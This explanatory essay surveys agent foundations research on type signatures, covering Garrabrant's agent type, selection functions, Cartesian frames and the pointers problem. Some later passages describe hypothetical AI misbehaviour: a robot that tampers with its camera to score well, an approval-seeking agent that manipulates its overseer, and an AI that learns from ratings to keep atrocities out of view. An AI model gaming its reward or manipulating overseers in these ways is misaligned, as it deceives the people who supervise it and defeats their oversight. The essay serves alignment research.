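# Asking for the type signature first in agent foundations research

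## What it means to ask for inputs and outputs before mechanisms

Agent foundations research seeks a mathematical understanding of agents, their goals and their models of the world. People pursue it mostly to help with AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what humans want. *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations?*, an online dialogue between researchers, describes the field as roughly the conceptual and formal work on agency, intelligent behaviour and alignment. This description is meant to be broader than the older style of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose work in this area drew on decision theory and logic.

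The field has few settled concepts. The wiki page *Deconfusion* says that researchers have strong intuitions that certain formal objects should exist, but they don't yet know how to define them. Deconfusion is the work of making a muddled concept clear enough to reason with, before any application. *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions* (Soares, 2018) describes the goal as being able to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense", and uses infinity as an example. A child who hears that 8 plus infinity is still infinity may subtract infinity from both sides and get 8 = 0. The best mathematicians of 1700 were not much better off, and it took later work, above all Georg Cantor's, to produce concepts that a student can now simply learn.

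One habit in agent foundations research is to ask for a thing's type signature before proposing how it works. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, has argued for this most strongly, and Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who did much of his work at MIRI, has used it in his own way. The support for it comes from forum posts, comments and a few theorems, and no study has measured whether it improves research.

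### Signatures and type errors

The term "type signature" comes from programming, where it means a statement of what kinds of input a function takes and what kind of output it gives. AISafety.info's *What are "type signatures"?* gives the example of adding 3, which takes a number and returns a number (number → number). Multiplying by 2 has the same signature, but counting the letters in a word has the signature word → number.

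Sorting has the signature list → list. Merge sort cuts the list in half, sorts each half and merges the results. Insertion sort takes the items one at a time and puts each in its place. These are different mechanisms, or procedures for turning the input into the output, but they share a signature. A function that reverses a list also has this signature, so the signature is far from a full description of sorting.

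We can sometimes prove things about a whole class of mechanisms without choosing one. A reader's review posted under Wentworth's *Selection Theorems* (2021) illustrates this with sorting. A list of n items can arrive in n! different orders. Each comparison between two items has two outcomes, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k orders. Any algorithm that sorts by comparing, including one nobody has written yet, therefore needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case, which grows like n log n. Three items, for example, have six possible orders, and two comparisons can distinguish at most four, so every such algorithm sometimes needs a third. The signature list → list isn't enough to prove this bound, because a function that returns its input unchanged has that signature and makes no comparisons. The proof also needs the requirement that the output be in order and the assumption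 that the mechanism works by comparing pairs.

A type error occurs when someone applies a concept to the wrong kind of thing or leaves out an input the concept needs. Programmers encounter the first kind daily. For example, course notes from Loyola Marymount University point out that a program can open a socket but not an integer. Wentworth has compared analysis that ignores types to subtracting 3 from "cookie". Soares's puzzle about infinity is also an error of the first kind, since ordinary subtraction takes finite numbers and the child applies it to something else.

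Missing inputs are harder to spot. Distance takes two places and returns a length, but "How far is Paris?" supplies only one place. The answer is therefore a function from places to lengths, not a single length. In conversation, the listener fills in "from here" and nobody notices the gap. With a less familiar concept, the speakers may each fill the gap differently and then argue about the answer. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *Meaningful questions have return types* describes the usual symptom, which is that people debate a yes or no when the right answer is a function that takes many inputs and returns a yes or no.

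In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) diagnose a problem of this sort in the textbook picture of an agent. In that picture, the environment is a function from actions to outcomes, and the agent picks an action by comparing the outcomes the function returns for each. A real agent is part of the environment it is trying to influence and isn't given such a function, so it has to optimize something "not of type 'function'". The problem is with the kind of object the theory uses, so it remains whatever algorithm the agent runs.

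### Wentworth's wider sense

In September 2021, Wentworth broadened the term in *Selection Theorems*, which proposes looking for results about which agent type signatures a selection process such as evolution will favour. For this purpose, he treats an agent's type signature as the answer to three questions. He illustrates the questions with the coherence theorems, which show that any strategy not dominated by another is equivalent to maximizing expected utility.

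- Representation: what data structure can stand for the agent and its main parts? In the coherence theorems it is a probability distribution plus a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers.
- Interfaces: what passes between the parts, and between the agent and its environment? Here the distribution and the utility function both take the outcomes of bets, which the environment specifies in advance. Observations come in and update the distribution by Bayes' rule. Actions go out.
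- Embedding: how does this abstract structure relate to the low-level system that implements it? In the coherence theorems the link is behavioural only. The system acts as if it had the distribution and the utility function, and it touches the world through the bets and nothing else.

Only the question about interfaces would count as a signature in most programming languages. The other two concern what a programmer would call the implementation. According to AISafety.info, signatures are appealing because they let people reason about future systems without worrying about the underlying technical details. Wentworth gives up some of that freedom so that he can include questions like whether agent-like behaviour implies an agent-like internal architecture, which a list of inputs and outputs can't express. This broader usage has also confused at least one reader with an interest in type theory,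 who complained of getting lost whenever alignment researchers ask for "the type signature of an agent".

### The order of work

Neither Wentworth nor Garrabrant seems to have written the habit down as a procedure. The steps below are a reconstruction from how they work.

1. Name the object: a goal, a world model, an agent.
2. List candidate inputs and outputs. For a utility function the candidate inputs include bet outcomes, states of the world and whole histories of the world.
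3. Check each candidate against ordinary uses of the concept.
4. Look for type errors, especially missing inputs.
5. Only then look for a mechanism.

The third step is the least like ordinary mathematics, because a candidate signature for "goal" has to match what people mean by goals. Otherwise, the researcher is describing a different concept. A theorem can be good without matching anything in the world, as Alex Altair points out in *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* (2025).

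Wentworth went through nearly the whole sequence when a reader of his essay *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022) asked how a search for human values turns into questions about world models. He replied with an invented conversation between a philosopher and an alignment researcher, neither of whom proposes a mechanism for wanting. The philosopher begins a puzzle in which Alice and Bob both want an apple, and the researcher interrupts to ask what "wanting" is. The philosopher offers a utility function. They test it by checking that someone who wants the apple would accept trades that bring it and refuse trades that lose it, which is roughly right, though people don't always do what gets them what they want. The researcher, who is trying to code the example in Python, then asks what the inputs of the utility functions are. The standard reply is random variables in Alice's and Bob's world models,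 but nothing so far ties a variable in Alice's head to an actual apple. She might instead want a certain pattern in her own sense data.

Another reader thought the researcher was being pedantic, because the puzzle about two people and one apple works without world models. The apple can have a single property, its owner, and Alice's utility can be 1 if the owner is Alice and 0 otherwise. This seems correct for the philosopher's puzzle, but it would not help someone identify a trained neural network's goals, since the network doesn't come with a labelled "owner" field. How far to pursue questions about types depends on what the concept is for.

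Wentworth's research advice, *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* (2022), doesn't state a rule that inputs and outputs come before mechanisms, though it would be the natural place for one. Its principles are to tackle the hard parts of the problem, have an intuitive story, operationalize, derive the ontology instead of assuming it, and open the black box. Two of them give similar advice. "Operationalize" is for people who stay vague forever, and "derive the ontology" (find out from the system which things it contains) is for people who commit to a convenient formalization too early. "Open the black box" conflicts with the rule, at least if a signature means only inputs and outputs, because it warns against stopping at purely behavioural theorems, although Wentworth agreed in the comments that one can start from them. *Selection Theorems* also lists starting from an intuitively plausible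 signature as only one suggestion, and the next is to start from the selection process and see which signature comes out. Wentworth therefore seems to treat the signature as a good place to start, but not a required one.

The nearest thing to an explicit rule comes from another writer's essay, *Meaningful questions have return types*, which advises anyone stuck on a philosophical question to ask what type of answer would settle it. "Is the universe deterministic?" accepts a yes or a no, but hearing "yes" would leave most askers as puzzled as before, so the essay replaces it with "How could I tell if the universe is deterministic?" It advises an asker who can't find any return type to go back to something more basic. This covers only half of the habit, because the advice is about outputs and the trouble with Paris was with the inputs. One commenter on the essay says Wentworth is "very keen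 on people defining type signatures", which is second-hand evidence but fits what he does.

### Definitions, desiderata and true names

A signature is weaker than a definition. List → list admits sorting, reversing and many other operations, whereas a definition of sorting admits only sorting. Some programming languages, however, have types so precise that "a rearrangement of the input in ascending order" is itself a type, so a signature in them can be a complete specification. *Riffing on the agent type* (2022) uses "type signature of agency" in this strong sense, where a type qualifies only if the programs that fit it do everything that interests the writer about agents. That is a much stricter standard than the one list → list meets, and claims about "the" signature of agency are hard to assess without knowing which standard the speaker means.

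A list of desiderata instead states which properties a finished system should have, such as keeping its values stable when it modifies itself. Wentworth has described MIRI's past work as driven mainly by such lists. His example is the problem of "tiling" agents, which build copies or successors of themselves. MIRI modeled them as proof systems that prove things about successor proof systems. Wentworth's own first thought was to treat a self-copying agent as a baseline model of evolution and compare it with real organisms. His view of MIRI is common, but Garrabrant disputed it, arguing that MIRI's researchers had aimed at agency in general all along. Wentworth granted that a general theory had always been in the background but maintained that it was seldom the main target. Researchers can also combine desiderata with a type signature, as in the lower bound on sorting, which needed both the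 signature and the requirement that the output be in order.

Wentworth is ultimately looking for what he calls a true name, a mathematical formulation of a concept that still holds when something optimizes hard against it. He justifies this in *Why Agent Foundations?* with Goodhart's law, by which a proxy for something valuable stops being a good proxy once it becomes a target. In his story, a Soviet factory rewarded for the number of nails it made produced tiny useless ones, and when the planners switched to total weight, it produced huge useless ones. An AI that optimizes for what human raters label "good" is also targeting a proxy, with far more optimizing power than the factory.

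He thinks some formulations escape this, and his example is a device that leaks radio signals. Ensuring that the leak has zero correlation with the internal signals does not make the device safe, because an adversary can use higher-order statistics. For example, let X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and let Y = X². Their correlation is zero, but anyone who sees Y knows whether X is zero. Mutual information, the average of log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))], is about 0.92 bits here, and it is zero only when the variables are independent. If the leak has zero mutual information with the internal signals, an adversary can learn nothing about them from it.

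For numerical signals, correlation and mutual information have the same type signature, since each takes a joint distribution over two variables and returns a number. Correlation is a breakable proxy, while mutual information is Wentworth's model example of a true name, so having the right signature isn't enough to make something a true name.

A definition can still fail because its type signature is wrong. A commenter on the essay objected that an adversary can recover the secret key even when the radio leak and the key have zero mutual information, by also using a third quantity such as the device's electricity use. Suppose the key is one random bit, the electricity use is another, and the radio signal is 1 exactly when they differ. The radio signal alone carries no information about the key, but combined with the electricity use it reveals the key completely. The fix is to require that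 the radio signal be independent of the key and the electricity use taken jointly, so the original measure, applied only to the radio signal and the key, was missing an input.

Another reader pointed out that a finite number of measurements can't confirm that mutual information is exactly zero. Wentworth answered that Goodhart problems come from proxies that fail to generalize, not from proxies that are slightly off. If a proxy stays within ε of the true utility everywhere, then the option that maximizes the proxy has a true utility within 2ε of the best available, because the proxy can overrate the chosen option by at most ε and underrate the best one by at most ε. The argument is sound, but it depends heavily on the proxy being that accurate everywhere.

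Another commenter questioned the essay's original definition of a true name as a "sufficiently precise" formulation, doubting that precision was the important feature, since on one reading it is the opposite of generality. To the commenter, robustness to optimization seemed closer, but more like a consequence of having a true name than its essence. Wentworth changed "precise" to "robust" and agreed that robustness was probably not the true name of true names either, though it might be a sufficient condition.

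Wentworth's test for a good formulation of a concept is to show, by proof and by experiment, that whatever satisfies it also has the other properties people expect of the concept. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a podcast interview, he compares this to Newton, who had to work out force, mass and acceleration together and could trust the concepts because F = ma related them so neatly. Modularity is his example of a concept that still lacks such a formulation. Researchers usually measure a neural network's modularity with a score computed from its graph of connections, but he suspects the right notion concerns information flowing between subsystems. He expects theorems about the wrong notion to assume a lot and conclude little. Part of his doubt is that a connection graph may be the wrong kind of input for the measure.

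### Analogues in physics and programming

Physicists have a similar check in dimensional analysis. Adding metres to seconds is a type error, and one LessWrong commenter has called dimensional analysis an instance of type-signature checking. But it can also determine much of a formula. Suppose the period of a pendulum making small swings depends only on its length L, its mass and the gravitational acceleration g. The only combination with units of time is √(L/g), so the mass drops out and the period must be a constant times √(L/g). Mechanics is needed only to find the constant, 2π. This works because units multiply and cancel. Nothing comparable happens with "action" or "outcome", so a researcher who has the right signature for an agent should not expect it to determine nearly as much of the theory.

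Programming offers a closer match. The textbook *How to Design Programs* teaches students to write a function's signature and a one-line statement of purpose first, then examples, then the body. DSPy, a framework for building software on language models, goes further because the programmer writes a signature such as "document -> summary" and a compiler generates the prompt. Fields in DSPy are plain text by default, so "document -> summary" and "question -> answer" have the same types and differ only in their field names. The compiler still needs data and a metric to tune the prompt.

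There is little evidence that these analogues are sources of the habit. The vocabulary comes from programming. Soares reports that by 2018 MIRI was writing much of its new code in Haskell, a language with a strict type system, and often thinking about that code through type theory, so the idea was familiar where Garrabrant worked. That doesn't show where he or Wentworth picked up the habit.

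## The signature of an agent

Garrabrant proposed the signature *(A → B) → A* for agents in a short 2018 post of the same name. A is an action and B is its consequence. The inner arrow, A → B, maps each action to its consequence, so it works as a prediction. The whole expression takes such a prediction and returns an action. For someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella, the input is the prediction that carrying it leads to staying dry and leaving it leads to getting wet, and the output is to carry it.

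Garrabrant called the post a rant and warned that it would contain type errors. He asked readers to interpret the arrows first as causes, though the arrows can also be functions. On the causal reading, A happens because A leads to B. People carry umbrellas because umbrellas keep them dry, and they would leave them at home if umbrellas leaked. A sneeze may frighten the cat, but that isn't why it happens, since it would also happen if the cat were deaf. Garrabrant also called the signature "consequentialism" and "doing things on purpose".

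The two readings differ when the agent's prediction is wrong. Let f be the agent's prediction, t the true link from actions to outcomes, and k the agent. The agent takes the action k(f). A commenter under the post points out that f(k(f)) is the outcome the agent aims at, while t(k(f)) is the outcome it gets. Someone who opens an umbrella without knowing it has a hole aims to stay dry but gets wet. They opened it on purpose, but its ability to keep them dry can't have caused the action, because it had no such ability. The causal reading therefore requires predictions that are at least roughly true.

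Argmax is the standard function of this type. It takes a function that scores every action and returns an action with the highest score, so its signature is (A → ℝ) → A, where ℝ is the real numbers. Here B is a number, so the scoring function already includes a judgment of how good each outcome is. Nothing in the general signature, (A → B) → A, represents that judgment separately, so the agent's preferences have to be part of the function that the outer arrow represents.

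Garrabrant thinks gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, roughly fits this signature too. Suppose the algorithm is minimizing x², starting from x = 3. The gradient there is 6, so a small change in x should change x² by about six times as much. With a step size of 0.1, the algorithm turns this prediction into a change of −0.6 and moves to 2.4. It takes in a map from small changes in x to small changes in the score, and outputs a small change in x. He admits that this example is more of a stretch. One reason is that the algorithm doesn't pick the change with the best predicted result. In a straight-line prediction, a bigger step always looks better, so the step size has to be set some other way. A commenter adds natural selection, in which a mutation spreads because of its effect on fitness. That suits the causal reading better, because the process depends on the mutation's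 actual effect and involves no prediction.

### Two actions and two outcomes

The smallest case where a choice can matter has two actions, left and right, and two outcomes, good and bad, which allow four predictions.

| Prediction | Left leads to | Right leads to | Does the choice matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | good | no |
| 2 | good | bad | yes |
| 3 | bad | good | yes |
| 4 | bad | bad | no |

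A function of type (A → B) → A assigns left or right to each of the four predictions, so there are 2⁴ = 16 such functions. Four pick the better action under predictions 2 and 3, and differ only in how they break the ties. Another four pick the worse action both times. The other eight pick left both times or right both times. Two of these never change their action, and the other six change it only when the choice makes no difference.

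The signature therefore allows a function that chooses sensibly, one that chooses perversely, and one that ignores the prediction. Only a quarter of the functions with this signature reliably get the good outcome when it is possible.

The same thing shows up in programming. A commenter on Garrabrant's post searched Hoogle, a search engine for Haskell functions, and found nothing with this type. No function can have this type for arbitrary A and B, because if there are no actions, there is nothing to return. A programmer who has one action, and knows nothing else about A or B, can write only one such function, which always returns that action. Anything that looks like choosing needs further knowledge, such as a ranking of the outcomes and a way to search through the actions.

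### What a chooser has to forget

With four predictions and only two actions, at least two predictions must produce the same action, so an observer can't always infer the prediction from the action. Adding actions doesn't help, because n actions and two outcomes give 2ⁿ predictions, which is always more than n.

Garrabrant calls the outer arrow "lossy" for this reason, and he derives the loss from Lawvere's fixed point theorem, a general result behind many diagonal arguments. If an agent lost nothing, different predictions would always produce different actions, so we could label each prediction with the action it produces. We could then build a new prediction that gives each action the opposite of the outcome it has under the prediction it labels. (If an action labels nothing, either outcome will do.) The new prediction disagrees with every labelled prediction about the action that labels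 it, so the new prediction has no label, which contradicts the assumption. The argument needs only a way to change every outcome into a different one, here by swapping good and bad, which is possible whenever there are at least two outcomes.

One commenter thought this made the theorem nearly useless, since it only means that two predictions can share a best action. That seems right for ordinary sets, since people carry the same umbrella whether they expect light or heavy rain.

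Garrabrant wanted the loss for a different purpose, which was to make sense of games. In a game between two players, fixing the second player's action leaves the first with a function from their own actions to their own utility, A₁ → U₁. The first player turns this into an action, which in turn gives the second player a function A₂ → U₂, and the second player turns that into an action. The chain starts at A₂ and ends at A₂:

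A₂ → (A₁ → U₁) → A₁ → (A₂ → U₂) → A₂

He says that this cycle makes no sense unless the agents lose enough information to prevent a contradiction. In matching pennies, for example, each player shows one side of a coin. The first player wins if the sides match, and the second wins if they differ. If the second player shows heads, the first shows heads too, so the second shows tails, which contradicts the starting assumption.

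But both of these players already lose information in the theorem's sense, since each maps four predictions to two actions. The loss that Lawvere's theorem guarantees is therefore not enough to remove the contradiction in games. Game theorists usually let the players randomize, which changes the type of an action from a side of a coin to a probability of showing heads. If both players choose a probability of one half, neither has a reason to change.

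### Selection functions

Years before Garrabrant's post, Martín Escardó and Paulo Oliva had developed a theory of functions with this type for use in logic and computation. In *Selection Functions, Bar Recursion, and Backward Induction* (2009), they call any function of type (X → R) → X a selection function. In a game, they think of it as a policy that picks a move once the player knows how each move affects the outcome.

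Selection functions have counterparts called quantifiers, which have type (X → R) → R and return an outcome instead of a choice. For someone looking for the cheapest hotel, the selection function returns the hotel and the quantifier returns its price. A selection function ε achieves a quantifier φ if φ(p) = p(ε(p)) for every function p from choices to outcomes, meaning that the choice ε returns always leads to the outcome φ returns.

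This equation adds a requirement that the bare signature lacks. In the case of left and right, let φ return "good" whenever at least one action leads to good. Four of the 16 functions then satisfy the equation, the four that pick the better action. Similarly, list → list became useful for sorting only together with the requirement that the output be in order. Some aims can't be achieved by any agent. For example, a quantifier that always returns "good" has no selection function, because sometimes both actions lead to bad. Only four of the 16 quantifiers in this small case have selection functions.

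Neither author offers the type as a test for agency. In his talk *The ubiquitous selection monad* (2011), Escardó allowed a selection function to pick the best item, the cheapest, any item at all or "something odd", and his theory also includes the functions that always return the same item. However, *Monad Transformers for Backtracking Search* (2014) lists "a generalised notion of rationality" and a generalised form of search among the intuitions for selection functions.

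The most useful part of the theory concerns how two choosers combine. Escardó and Oliva, in *Sequential Games and Optimal Strategies*, imagine a driver who picks a petrol station and an owner of all the stations who then picks the fuel the driver must buy. The driver wants to pay little and the owner wants to charge a lot. Suppose the prices per litre are:

| Station | Petrol | Diesel |
|---|---|---|
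| North | 1.50 | 1.90 |
| South | 1.80 | 1.60 |

We work backwards, first finding the owner's choice b(x) at each station x, which is diesel at North and petrol at South. The driver then compares the resulting prices, 1.90 at North and 1.80 at South, and picks South. If q(x, y) is the price of fuel y at station x, ε is the driver's selection function and δ is the owner's, then b(x) = δ(y ↦ q(x, y)), the driver's choice is a = ε(x ↦ q(x, b(x))), and the result is the pair (a, b(a)).

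The combined function has type (X × Y → R) → X × Y. This is again the type of a selection function, now one that chooses pairs, so more choosers can be added in the same way. Escardó and Oliva prove that when each player in a sequential game maximizes their own payoff, the combination returns a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing only their own move. With different selection functions, the same construction searches for values that make a logical formula true. The type therefore leads to theorems about how choosers combine, but these theorems don't settle which things count as agents.

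The order of choice matters. If the owner had to name the fuel before the driver named the station, the owner would choose diesel and the driver would pay 1.60 at South instead of 1.80. Taking turns also prevents Garrabrant's cycle. The driver's prediction includes the owner's reply, so nobody has to know a choice that depends on their own. If the players of matching pennies took turns, the second to move would win. The method doesn't cover players who move at the same time, the case that troubled Garrabrant.

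Researchers still use the theory in programming. *Handling the Selection Monad (Full Version)* (Plotkin and Xie, 2025) treats R as a set of losses, and its first example is argmin, which picks the option with the smallest loss.

### The signature in causal diagrams

In January 2020, Wentworth worked out what the signature would mean in a causal diagram, which draws an arrow from each cause to its effect and allows no loops. He argued that an agent's action depends on a model of its consequences, and that this model comes before the action. There is therefore no loop, even though the action seems to depend on the consequences themselves. He drew the model as a small diagram inside a cloud, with an arrow from the cloud to the action.

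Wentworth's example is an investor who can put in anything from $0 to $1. Suppose the payout is 1.5 times the investment. An investor who maximizes net gain puts in $1, and so does a machine with a fixed setting of $1. If someone intervenes and fixes the payout at $1.50 regardless of the investment, the maximizer stops investing, because the money comes anyway, while the machine still puts in $1. He concluded that models with agents and models without them differ only in their predictions about interventions and counterfactuals.

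This is also the right test for the 16 functions. Someone who sees an agent go left under prediction 2 has to change the prediction and look again to tell whether it prefers the good outcome or would go left anyway. But the intervention has to reach the agent's model. If nobody tells the investor that the payout is now fixed, the investor will still put in the dollar and look like the machine. A reader asked Wentworth why his notation didn't separate the actual model from the agent's beliefs about it. He replied that the two are the same for the idealized agents of game theory, and that where they differ, describing the system as an agent no longer works.

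In the comments he also wondered whether anything that takes a model as input in this way can be described as maximizing some utility, perhaps a very artificial one. This is trivially true in the small case. If a utility rates good and bad the same, every action is a best action, so all 16 functions maximize it. The description is informative only if we exclude utilities like this one.

Two recent essays use the agent type more loosely. *Separating prediction from goal seeking*, from March 2026, treats predicted outcomes as an input to the choice of action and argues that people should keep their goals out of the prediction. Someone who can't bear to imagine a project failing will think failure is improbable and be unprepared for it. In the earlier notation, their wishes have changed f, so the aim f(k(f)) looks fine but the result t(k(f)) doesn't. The advice seems sensible, but it doesn't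 follow from the signature, which doesn't restrict where f comes from. The evidence is the author's observation of themselves and other people.

An essay from November 2025 about power-seeking starts from Garrabrant's later description of agency as a kind of time travel, in which the future affects the past through an agent's predictions. It then argues that agents that put the most into gaining power will outcompete the rest. The agent type supports only the starting point. Of the 16 functions, four steer towards the bad outcome and eight don't steer at all, so the conclusion depends on separate claims about competition.

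In October 2021, Wentworth called the signature the right basic setup at a high level but noted that it does not specify the types of the actions and outcomes. He also asked how anything in the physical world comes to have this structure, since low-level physics contains no clouds. He hoped that a model with this signature could summarize some chunks of the world, and that theorems about selection would show when this is possible.

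### When the agent has no function to optimize

Garrabrant and Demski's *Embedded Agency* raises the harder problem that a real agent may never have the input the signature requires. Its example agent, Emmy, is part of the world she acts on. She takes only one action, and which one she takes is a fact about that world, so she has no function to feed into argmax. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that nobody can yet describe optimization by such an agent, even in theory, without "major type errors".

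Their main example offers an agent a $5 bill or a $10 bill. The agent knows its own source code and looks for proofs about what each action leads to. If it proves "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0", it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Surprisingly, an agent that searches long enough takes the $5. If a proof of the quoted sentence exists, the agent finds it and takes the $5, so "the agent takes the $10" is false. In logic a false statement implies anything, including that the agent gets $0, so the quoted sentence is true. A proof of the sentence would therefore make it true, and by Löb's theorem this is enough for a proof to exist.

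In terms of types, the agent has mistaken a set of true implications for a function. A function gives each action exactly one outcome. Once the agent takes the $5, "if I take the $10, I get 10" and "if I take the $10, I get 0" are both true, so the implications don't determine an outcome for the $10. Conditional probability also fails, because an agent certain that it won't take the $10 has to divide by zero to calculate what would follow if it did.

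Garrabrant's later theory of Cartesian frames starts from a different signature. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) defines a frame as a set A of the agent's options, a set E of states of the environment, and a function A × E → W that gives the world resulting from each pair. In the paper's example, a driver chooses between two roads, and numbers represent how much she likes each result.

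| | Rain | Cloud | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaside road | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| Highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Each column is a prediction in the earlier sense, a function from the driver's options to outcomes. The frame collects these predictions but has no outer arrow that returns an action. Garrabrant's *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* explicitly limits the theory to what an agent could do, not what it does or should do. The theory also assumes that the agent can choose freely, so it gives Emmy no way to evaluate the bill she won't take. Cartesian frames do change the status of the boundary between agent and environment, since many frames can fit the same set of worlds and each is only one way to divide them.

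The theory also derives the agent's inputs and outputs from the frame instead of taking them as basic. An agent controls a fact if, in every environment, one of its options guarantees the fact and another prevents it, with the same two options working throughout. It can observe a fact if, for any two of its options, it has a third that matches the first whenever the fact holds and the second whenever it doesn't. For example, an agent that can only carry an umbrella or leave it behind can't observe rain. If it gains the options "carry it only in rain" and "carry it only in sun", it can observe rain.

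It follows that no agent can both observe and control the same fact if there is at least one possible environment. An agent that controls a fact has one option that guarantees it and another that prevents it. To observe the fact as well, the agent would need a third option that matches the preventing option whenever the fact holds and the guaranteeing option whenever it doesn't. No such option can exist, because in any environment where the fact held under the third option, it would also have to hold under the preventing option, and in any environment where it failed, it would also have to fail under the guaranteeing option.

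## The signatures of world models and human values

Garrabrant's example of the two roads doesn't specify what the driver is rating. It could be the actual weather, the view through her windscreen, or her belief afterwards that the trip went well. In October 2021, Wentworth wrote that economists and AI researchers have a surprisingly large blind spot about this question of what a utility function takes as input.

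People usually justify utility functions by citing the coherence theorems, which cover only outcomes an agent can bet on. They then define those functions over whole world states or histories, which the agent often can't bet on. Wentworth doesn't think this is wrong, because he doubts that human values take bet outcomes as inputs. He thinks human values take latent variables, which are quantities in a person's world model that the person infers rather than observes directly.

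His main essay on the subject is *The Pointers Problem* (2020). In a later review of it, he describes a case that distinguishes between the candidates. Some people pay to have their names engraved on a plaque that is due to leave the solar system on a spacecraft. If someone removes the plaque just before launch, the buyers may never find out.

| Candidate input | What the buyers would be rating | Difficulty |
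|---|---|---|
| Outcome of a bet | Whether they win a bet that their names are on board | Nobody can settle the bet |
| Observation | The receipt and the photographs | Forged photographs would do just as well |
| World state | Every particle, including those in the plaque | Nobody knows the full state or thinks in particles |
| World history | Every particle at every moment, including how the names got there | The same, at every moment |
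| Latent variable | "Our names are on board", in their own model | It may match nothing in the world |

As with the 16 functions, calling something a utility maximizer is trivial if any utility function is allowed. Wentworth wants to know in what sense the bacterium *E. coli* approximately maximizes expected utility and a rock doesn't. A utility function that gives 1 to the history of the world that actually happens and 0 to all others makes both of them maximizers, so the choice of the function's input matters here too.

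Wentworth also questions the usual output. He thinks a goal should return several utilities, one for each subagent inside the agent. Suppose one part of a person wants money and another wants free time. A job that scores (3, 1) for the two parts is neither better nor worse than one that scores (1, 3), but a job that scores (3, 3) is better than both. He finds that this fits people well, and that many moral insights feel like trades in which no part loses.

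### How the input changes behaviour

*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* (Evan Hubinger and Mark Xu, 2021) works out how agents differ when their utility functions take different inputs. It assumes a sharp boundary between agent and environment, but lists this assumption as a problem because no such boundary exists in reality. In this model, the environment produces an observation, which changes the agent's internal state. The internal state determines an action, which changes the environment.

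A utility function can rate any of these four things. A paperclip maximizer rates the environment by the number of paperclips in it. A game-playing program may rate its observation of the score. Hubinger and Xu also imagine a "happiness bot" that rates its own internal state and a "twitch-bot" that rates only the act of twitching. Some agents combine types, such as a utilitarian who wants good consequences but refuses to do certain things to get them.

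Suppose a robot gets 10 points for a tidy room. It loses 3 points for the effort of tidying the room, or 1 point for the effort of taping a photograph of a tidy room over its camera. If the 10 points depend on the environment, tidying scores 7 and taping scores −1, so the robot tidies. If they depend on the observation, tidying still scores 7 but taping scores 9, so the robot tampers with its camera. A robot that doesn't know it can fool its camera tidies in both cases.

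People call it "wireheading" when an agent fools its own sensors or stimulates its own brain. Hubinger and Xu think the word is confused, because such agents are simply maximizing utility functions that don't take the environment as input. They ask whether twitch-bot is wireheading and find that neither answer seems reasonable.

A utility function can also rate the agent's decision rule, the function from its internal states to its actions. Suppose an agent wants a human overseer's approval. If it picks the action that will bring the most approval, it has a reason to manipulate the overseer, for example by persuading them that it is conscious and deserves reward. If it instead picks the decision rule that the overseer approves of most, it has no direct reason to manipulate, since a rule that includes obvious manipulation would get low approval. Hubinger and Xu warn that it might still pick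 a rule that only looks safe.

We can rarely tell from an agent's behaviour which input its utility function takes. In their example, Alice refuses to enter a perfect virtual reality, which suggests that she cares about the real environment. But she might care only about her observations and intensely dislike observing herself enter the simulation. Hubinger and Xu would choose the first description because it is simpler. The exceptions are artificial, such as an environment that consists of one switch. If an agent that could leave the switch alone keeps flipping it, then (ignoring ties) its utility function takes more than the switch's position as input.

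This makes it hard to train an agent to have a particular signature. Rewarding an agent for actions that win approval looks the same as rewarding it for creating situations in which its actions win approval. Hubinger and Xu expect the biases of the training process to determine which kind of agent results. They suggest rewarding the right kind of internal reasoning directly, but this would require better tools for looking inside networks.

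### The pointers problem

Wentworth's argument that human values take latent variables as inputs has roughly these premises:

1. People value things they can't see, such as the happiness of people they will never meet.
2. Nobody can work out the state of the whole world, so people's values depend on facts they will never know.
3. More thinking wouldn't solve this, because nobody has enough data, even in principle.
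4. More data of the same kind wouldn't solve it either, because values depend on what is going on inside things that look alike. A smile may not be a happy one.
5. The missing inputs aren't just low-level details. People care about humans, trees and cars, and they did so before anyone had heard of quantum fields.
6. Some of the things people care about may not exist.
7. People care about how things are, not about their own estimates. Tricking someone into thinking that all is well doesn't make it so.

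The last premise seems to require the actual world as the input. But premises 5 and 6 imply that the inputs are things in a person's own model, some of which may not exist in the world.

Let M be the set of situations a person's model can describe, and let W be the set of states the world can be in. The person's utility function U has type M → ℝ. Asking whether their values are "actually satisfied" means applying U to a member of W, which U doesn't accept. This is why Wentworth calls such talk a type error. If we had a translation g of type W → M, we could calculate U(g(w)) for a world state w.

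Suppose someone wants ghosts to be happy. If an AI convinces her that they are, it changes only her estimate of their happiness, and she wants more than that. But the AI can't make real ghosts happy, because there are none. Her utility function U takes the ghosts' happiness as an input, and that input has no value in the real world. We could count the nonexistent ghosts as neutral, count them as unhappy, or leave them out of the calculation. Each option is a different g, and U doesn't determine which one to use.

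A translation is more likely to exist for trees. Wentworth points out that even an alien could notice that examining one tree gives information about others, so the concept seems to correspond to a real pattern. Saying that values are satisfied is therefore a type error only until someone supplies the translation, and one probably exists for many ordinary values. Identifying the type error does not settle when a translation exists, how to find it, or what would make it correct. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem, because latent variables feel from the inside like pointers to real things.

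He illustrates the danger with an AI that shows someone pictures from different possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world, a genocide is quietly taking place in a distant country. The person doesn't notice it in the pictures and ranks this world about the same as one without a genocide. If some pictures do show mass graves, they probably come from news broadcasts, and the person ranks those worlds low. The AI may then learn that people prefer genocides to stay out of the news, because it has learned a function from pictures to ratings when the person's preference was about the worlds.

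Asking people to rank the AI's actions instead doesn't solve the problem, because they can't foresee all the effects and their models of the world may be inaccurate. Some actions may not fit into their models at all, just as genetic engineering wouldn't have fitted into a premodern thinker's model.

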